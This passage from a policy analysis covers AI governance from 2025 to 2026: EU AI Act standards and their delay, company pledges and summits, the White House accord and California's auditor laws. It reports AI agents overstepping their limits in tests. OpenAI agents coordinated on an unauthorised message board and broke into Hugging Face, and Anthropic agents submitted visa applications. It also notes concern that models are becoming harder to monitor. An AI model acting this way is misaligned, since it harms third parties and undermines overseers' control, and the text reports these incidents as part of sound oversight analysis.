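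The need for consensus slowed the work further, because an expert unhappy with a draft can keep objecting in the working group and then raise the same point through a national body. CEN and CENELEC effectively admitted the problem in October 2025 by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowing a standard to skip the final vote if national bodies had already approved it at the comment stage.

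By then JTC 21 had missed two deadlines, the first in April 2025. In June the Commission revised its request and extended the deadline to August, which left very little time for drafts with such serious gaps. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard covers only one article of the Act. A company that follows it can presume that its internal procedures comply, but not that its data are good enough or its system accurate.

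### The postponement

Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI part in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

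The Omnibus gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the aim is to allow standards and other support measures to be put in place. Without them, a small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and might have paid a fine for guessing wrong. As the convergence claim predicts, the law was ready before the technical infrastructure, and the legislature delayed the law. Companies could keep selling the systems in the meantime.

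The delay may also have a lasting effect. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool introduced in December 2027 would have to meet the rules, but one that enters service earlier that year could stay outside most of them for years. Mondaq adds that the position of public authorities is unclear.

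### Was it the standards or the lobbying?

Critics of the Omnibus think that industry used the missing standards as a pretext. The timing partly supports them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months. Some firms also wanted changes that had nothing to do with late standards. A shortage of standards might justify more time but not a permanent exclusion, yet UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* relays a Politico report that Siemens was a leading supporter of taking products covered by the EU's machinery rules out of the Act.

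The Commission had proposed to start the duties soon after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The adopted law makes those dates fixed, so companies would keep the full extension even if JTC 21 finished early. But fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they prevent a slow committee from affecting when the duties begin.

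The official explanation is still true, though incomplete, and the delays behind it did not require lobbying. JTC 21 had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Several countries had also been slow to set up their enforcement authorities.

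The two explanations are compatible. Missing standards made some delay easy to defend, and lobbying probably affected how long it lasted and what else went into the package. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence does not show that companies slowed the standards on purpose to win the delay, which would be a more serious accusation. Its sources complain that big companies pushed for weak standards, which is a different aim. A company that had got a weak standard would have had good reason to finish it quickly.

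### Why one process finished

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Finished | July 2025 | One standard by October 2026 |
| Who settled the text | Chairs appointed by the Commission | Experts by consensus, then national bodies by vote |
| Companies affected | Developers of general-purpose models | Makers of high-risk systems in many industries |
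| Detail required | Commitments, with much left to the company | Requirements that an inspector can test |
| If the process failed | Commission could write common rules | Commission could write common specifications |
| Legal effect | Helps a company show compliance | Presumption of compliance |

The chairs' authority is the best-supported explanation. They could hear an objection, reject it and publish the next draft, whereas the leader of a JTC 21 working group had to keep looking for wording that nearly everyone could accept. The chairs of the Do Not Track group had the same difficulty. The labelling code, which independent experts also drafted and finished, is a second case under the same Act. Two codes are a small sample, but they suggest that a process can handle many participants if someone has the power to settle disagreements.

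Both processes had a deadline and missed it, so a deadline alone was not enough. They differed in how firmly the date for the legal duties held. Model developers knew their duties would begin in August 2025, and the code was published about three weeks before. The date for high-risk systems later moved, but this cannot explain why JTC 21 was already behind schedule in April and August 2025, when the date in the Act was still August 2026. At most, the calls for a pause in mid-2025 may have reduced the pressure on JTC 21 afterwards.

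The number of companies probably mattered too, mainly because it made the subject broader. A few dozen companies develop general-purpose models, and they face similar technical problems. The makers of high-risk systems include banks, hospital suppliers and lift manufacturers, each with its own products and existing rules. Having more firms makes it harder to write one test that suits them all, though it need not cause more delay if the chairs can overrule them.

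The Commission had formally similar fallback powers for the code and the standards. If the code had not been ready by August 2025, it could have imposed common rules for models. If the standards were late or inadequate, it could write "common specifications", which would give companies the same presumption of compliance. But it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use this power, although it might issue guidance. A power the Commission does not plan to use puts little pressure on the committee writing the standards. It is harder to know how seriously the code's participants took the threat of common rules. Karen Yeung, a law professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, urged the Commission to write specifications through a more open process.

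Differences in the level of detail complicate all these comparisons. The code's drafters could ask a developer to define and explain its own limits for unacceptable risk. JTC 21 could not do the equivalent without failing the Commission's checklist. Part of the code's speed therefore came from leaving hard questions to the companies. A standard that did the same might also have been ready in 2025, but it would not have been much use to the women whom the hiring tool marked down.

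Secrecy does not seem to have sped up the standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to her, asking for the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be made public. The Commission had replied that drafts and minutes have no legal force and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. That argument has some legal basis, but it doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret.

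### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary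 of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. A year after the duty to publish that summary began, many developers had apparently not met one of the simplest requirements in the Act.

It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives the Office a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding and cites a separate article of the Act that lets the Commission require the information. Virkkunen says that the largest developers replied, so the question has not mattered much for them so far.

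The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests that summer were a harder case for the Office. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report is of limited use for incidents the company has not noticed. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties currently depend on what developers declare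 about themselves.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on which models were already on sale. According to sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, officials could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

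Bloomberg reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so a fine would also strain relations with the United States.

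## Company pledges and AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Since 2023 its government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies have no legal duty to keep. Britain, South Korea and India have collected similar promises at international summits.

| Pledge | What companies promised | Who signed | Who took part | Who checks |
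|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Eight commitments on testing, security, labelling and openness | 16 companies by July 2024 | The Biden administration and companies | No official body |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework, and to stop if they could not keep severe risks within its limits | 16 companies at first, 20 later | The British and South Korean governments and companies | No official body |
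| New Delhi, February 2026 | To share statistics on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages | Indian and international AI companies | India's government and companies, at a summit that also drew the public | No official body |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | President Trump, the Speaker of the House and executives | Auditors that each company hires |

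### Scoring the 2023 promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the first set of promises in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to tell governments and one another about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies further agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made sound and pictures, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer, were much vaguer.

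The promises were to last until laws on the same issues took effect, but the White House set up no way of checking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own words. A company got a point for an indicator if its published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, it is hard to say what a company has to do to "advance privacy".

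The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Amazon and Meta tied at 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score for this commitment of 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other findings. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot be higher than about 21%.

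The highest score was 92%, for marking AI-made media, but half of the companies got full credit because they made no audio or image models. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Six of the July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and scored higher than all the other companies. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%. The study can't separate the effect of signing early from the effects of joining the forum or being a large developer with staff to write safety documents. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that the promises changed anything.

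### What published documents can prove

A company may keep a promise without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done, and describing defences against theft in detail would help thieves. The 17% score for weight security therefore does not mean that most developers leave their weights unprotected. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, but others may have shared information that they were not free to disclose publicly.

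Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these scores, because such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. This is probably the study's best evidence that companies did not keep a promise.

Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for constructive steps even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company's statement that it tested its model also does not show that the tests were good.

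MIT Technology Review got similar results when it wrote to the seven original signatories on the first anniversary of their pledges. Six replied, and the magazine found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing and public reporting. These findings also depended on what companies said about themselves. Wang and colleagues want future pledges to state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report on each promise after six months.

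### Seoul's deadline

The Seoul pledge was more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies from China and the United Arab Emirates signed as well as American and European ones, which gave the pledge a wider reach than the White House commitments.

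Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document by a certain date. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks soon after the deadline. By then 20 companies had signed up, so 60% had published a framework, which was the simplest part of the pledge.

Some of the frameworks still lack the numerical thresholds that would make a company stop, as the Future of Life Institute's index showed. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a long document that never requires it to hold anything back. Even companies that set thresholds choose their own.

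### Dropping a pledge because of competition

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

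A serious argument supports this exception. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the public may end up with riskier systems, and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry behaves. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and then none of them stops. The exception also applies when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

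The Seoul pledge makes no exception for competition. Anthropic could still argue that it complies, because the pledge lets each signatory decide which risks are intolerable. The change supports the objection in *The AI Risk Spectrum* to safety promises that no outside body enforces.

### A different subject in New Delhi

India's government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI Impact Summit that same month. Fortune (2026) counted them among the summit's tangible outputs. The signatories promised to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, which would help governments make policy on jobs and skills, according to techUK (2026), a British trade association. Their second promise was to test models in more languages and local settings. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that India's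 IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named four Indian signatories, including Sarvam and Soket, and called the rest "leading frontier AI companies".

Testing in more languages could improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in Hindi. But neither promise addresses when a company should hold back a dangerous model, which was the central point in Seoul.

Governments at the summit also endorsed a declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing it, after refusing to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. China also signed. The declaration describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding, which made wide agreement easier. At the same summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated that his government totally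 rejected global governance of AI.

### Why the summits do not follow up

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, blame the way governments organise the summits. They come from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, and from a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations campaign for a larger civil society role, so the team has an interest in the remedy it proposes, but its description of how the summits work is easier to check.

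The summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host sets a new agenda. Britain and South Korea focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, France on "action" in 2025, and India on spreading the benefits of AI in 2026. Governments did not confirm Switzerland as the 2027 host until the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-host the 2027 meeting and hold the one after it, but nobody had confirmed this as of April 2026. A small charity cannot easily raise money or prepare research for a summit when it does not know where the summit will be or what it will cover.

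No one has to report at a summit on the promises made at the previous one. For instance, the Seoul frameworks were due at a summit whose host had moved on to other priorities. Tewari and Hickok add in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (2026) that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to judge whether companies and countries keep their commitments.

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" at AI summits, in which civil society groups get more invitations to speak on panels but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and taking decisions. They report that civil society had little part in the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The Paris summit had a steering committee with several kinds of members, but their influence varied, and entry to the main event was restricted. India set up working groups, put civil society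 sessions on the official programme and let in the general public. Some 300,000 people came, according to Brookings. Yet the organisers did not admit civil society groups on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended.

The lack of follow-up probably explains more of the unkept promises than the exclusion of outside groups does. A charity that had helped write the agenda still could not have made a company publish its safety tests. But outsiders such as Wang and colleagues often do checks that no official body does, so excluding them also weakens accountability.

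Participants also disagree about what safety means. At a meeting that the Global Network Initiative co-hosted in New Delhi, some speakers said they worried more about biased systems and misinformation today than about catastrophic risks from future models. Tewari and Hickok report a proposal to stop waiting for an agreed definition and work together on harms that communities already suffer. Another suggestion was that large institutional buyers demand safer practices in their contracts. This may be more promising than another declaration, since pressure from buyers led to repairs at many Bangladeshi factories.

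### What the summits left behind

The summits' defenders can point to institutions that have outlasted any one agenda. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Brookings notes that it still convenes an international network of such institutes. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks. At the Paris summit, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced a system for companies to report how they apply a voluntary code from the G7 group of rich democracies. It is now working on a second version.

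Most of these are outputs, but the American institute has also affected what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let it examine their models directly for risks. For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with the government in their study. The summits deserve some of the credit, though the US government could have set up the institute without them.

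The United Nations now offers a more regular forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Official and specialist accounts differ on attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

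In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, praise the meeting as an important first step that "handed us the roadmap". They led its work on safe and trustworthy AI, so they have good reason to present it as a success, and Finlay heads Partnership on AI, which gets money from technology companies. Even so, they admit that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them have no structured way to talk to each other.

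Their main demand is stricter than any of the company pledges. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. For the UN itself, they propose four practical steps:

- The UN's scientific panel on AI should get a formal channel into the negotiations before the next session, in May 2027.
- The UN should combine existing documents, including the Seoul pledge, into a common safety baseline.
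- A trust fund should pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to take part.
- A few countries should test AI systems together in cross-border regulatory sandboxes.

The trust fund would directly help groups that cannot afford to attend. The baseline looks weaker, because collecting voluntary promises into one document does not make anyone keep them. The dialogue's conclusions are also general. The UN Innovation Network's page on the co-chairs' summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists as the first area of agreement that AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the meeting as a rare opportunity while other routes to international cooperation are closing. That is a fair reason to hold the meeting, but it sets a low standard for what the meeting should achieve.

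### The incidents of mid-2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 tested how companies behave after an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the second week of July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face saw the damage before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the records that could explain it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own over the following weeks.

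OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

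METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their assessment on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. According to TechInformed, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Outside investigators cannot properly reconstruct such an event without the developer's records, so they depend on the company's cooperation unless a law requires it to share them.

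In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An embedded evaluator could notice a problem before the company chose to disclose it, though the company would still decide whom to admit and what they could see.

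### What a company could do alone

The first of Amodei's three steps doesn't require anyone else's agreement, and neither does a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that could have helped them commercially, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. But they acted after public embarrassment, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after publishing its report on the attack. Anthropic paused selected work for a few weeks, which doesn't show that it would stop developing a model for months while its rivals continued.

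A longer or wider slowdown needs the cooperation of others. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need such a slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Even companies that want to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which limited what the chemical industry's association could do to its members.

Companies also need one another's help to learn from incidents, and the 2023 signatories had promised to share information. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for this, but Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven of them that information about risks was shared through the forum.

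The largest joint response was an open letter on cyber defence, which OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations published on 27 August. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face itself. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* calls on every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to share tested methods, and governments to pay for the defence of hospitals and water utilities that cannot afford it. It also calls on AI companies to give defenders access to capable models and to make sure that people can trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

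This is a sensible division of labour, since OpenAI cannot repair a hospital's old software. But as TechInformed points out, the letter sets no deadlines or funding amounts and does not say which signatories will do what. Some signatories also sell the protection it recommends. The password company 1Password, for example, used the occasion to mention its products for AI agents. Most of the letter is about helping potential victims defend themselves, with much less on how developers should control their own agents.

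### The White House accord

Before the break-ins, the federal government had arranged to look at some models before their release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for this, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should draw on "broad stakeholder input". Three months later the framework was still confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge whether companies were following it, and advocacy groups asked Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish it.

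Under the public accord of 29 September, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they gain access to other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. A board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

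The accord specifies who has to act inside a company more precisely than the 2023 commitments did, and it covers the kind of failure that had just occurred. Its main weakness is auditor independence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it, and the findings go to its own board. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets rules for that work and penalties for breaking them.

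The follow-up has been better than in 2023. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance. Anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor, but learning whether the audit finds anything will take much longer.

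It is less clear what happens if a company misses a deadline. In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the administration had released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has since said, in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), that companies are responsible if their products hack websites, and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems.

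The task force is due to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' standards. Clayton will therefore have almost no evidence on whether the accord works when he advises the president on what should follow it.

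Existing law may give the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force. A missed deadline would be easier to prove than a failure to "advance privacy", but the commission would still have to show that the promise misled consumers. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Trump, who calls the accord morally binding, has ruled out federal AI regulation.

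## California's law on independent AI verifiers

The federal accord lets each company pick its own auditor, but California has begun to regulate the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs the state to recognise independent verification organisations, or verifiers, which are outside bodies it considers fit to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither act requires an AI company to hire a verifier or an auditor.

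### The theory of competing regulators

The 2025 version of SB 813 closely resembled a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would work out the rules and tests and compete for clients, and the government could withdraw their licences if they failed to achieve that result.

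This could solve a problem, because officials often know less about AI than developers do and governments cannot match the salaries developers pay. Private regulators would have a reason to invest in better tests, because one that found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous fault could win clients. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, made a similar case to legislators. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's view that verifiers would be "dynamic institutions", able to adjust their oversight as technology and risks changed.

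Fathom pointed to three successful models: the board that sets American accounting standards, the cybersecurity frameworks of a federal agency called NIST, and LEED, a rating for green buildings. The accounting board and NIST write standards but do not sell approval to the companies that use them, so they are poor evidence of how competing, paid verifiers would behave. LEED is a closer comparison because building owners pay for their rating, but an inaccurate rating rarely endangers anyone.

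The main objection is that competition can reward leniency as well as skill. A developer choosing between two private regulators has a reason to prefer the one more likely to pass its model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to see which regulators' clients are doing badly. It would work much less well for catastrophes, which are too rare to expose a careless regulator in time.

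### From legal shield to official credential

SB 813 started as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into an AI bill in early 2025. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that its central idea then changed several times.

| Version | Who would recognise verifiers | Who would set the tests | What a developer would gain |
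|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Attorney General | Private organisations, under approved plans | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Later in 2025 | Attorney General | Private organisations, within the Attorney General's minimum rules | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Private organisations, under approved plans | A certificate without special legal protection |
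| June 2026 | A state agency, on a commission's criteria | The commission | A chance to show that it exceeded the legal minimum |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Verifiers propose methods and the agency judges their competence | An audit that a court can consider as evidence |

The early bill called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The Attorney General would designate them for three-year terms. The organizations would certify AI models and applications and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. Their plans had to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and models that escape control.

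Certification would have given developers an affirmative defence, so a company could have defeated a lawsuit by proving that its model was certified when the injury happened. The law firm Pillsbury noted an exception for intentional misconduct and advised clients that certification could become a "strategic asset". A developer would therefore have wanted the certificate even if it cared little about safety. But an injured person could have lost a case because a private certifier had missed a fault.

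The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would probably have protected developers much less than the defence, because people who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0 in April 2025. By January 2026 McNerney had removed the presumption and moved the Attorney General's role to a state commission, but verifiers would still have certified models and could have adopted their own regulations. Fathom and 21 individuals supported this version. Nine organisations opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies.

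These opponents probably had different reasons, and some of their objections may have been to earlier versions of the bill, which included legal protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". It was right about the incentives, since a developer would have paid for a certificate that no longer protected it in court. The Senate still passed the bill 31 to 7.

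The June version came closest to shared decision-making. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have had seven members: one from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state accountancy board, and the Attorney General or a deputy. The commission, rather than the verifiers, would have written the standards. Recognised verifiers would have been "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went well beyond what the law required.

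AI safety groups and the philanthropic Omidyar Network (2026) supported the June version. The committee described the opponents as technology trade associations. The legislature then dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency, and the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August. The bill faced the least opposition once it no longer included the legal shield or the commission, and by then it required very little of developers.

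Outside parties serve mostly as advisers. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It lists consumer, labour and civil society organisations only among those the agency consults "as appropriate".

### How the two acts fit together

AB 1405 applies to anyone who carries out what the acts call a covered AI audit. In such an audit, the auditor examines, for another party, the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An outside firm that checked whether a developer's procedures met this requirement would be doing a covered audit, but a laboratory that only tested whether a model could help someone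 make a weapon might not be.

An earlier draft of SB 813 defined the audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Changing the audit to a check on internal controls makes the auditor's task clearer, but a company with good procedures can still have a dangerous model. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

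From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit in California must be registered. Auditors must give the agency their qualifications, the laws they audit against and a written operating procedure, according to Mondaq. They must also pay an annual fee and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency expected an earlier version of the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

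The independence rules bar an auditor from taking on a client if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and from evaluating its own earlier work. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants in good standing can meet some of these requirements by following their profession's own rules, which the California Board of Accountancy enforces.

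Each audit report must set out:

- the scope, aims and limitations of the audit
- the results and the evidence for them
- how the company should fix any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the act.

The auditor gives this report to the company, and the registry lists the auditors but not their findings. Unlike California's acts, the national system that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would have outside evaluators publish their reviews of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions.

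SB 813 adds a second, voluntary level: recognition as a verifier. To qualify, a registered auditor must show that it has expertise in assessing AI risks, enough technical staff and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency can suspend or end this recognition. Auditors must register to conduct covered audits, but developers can choose whether to be audited.

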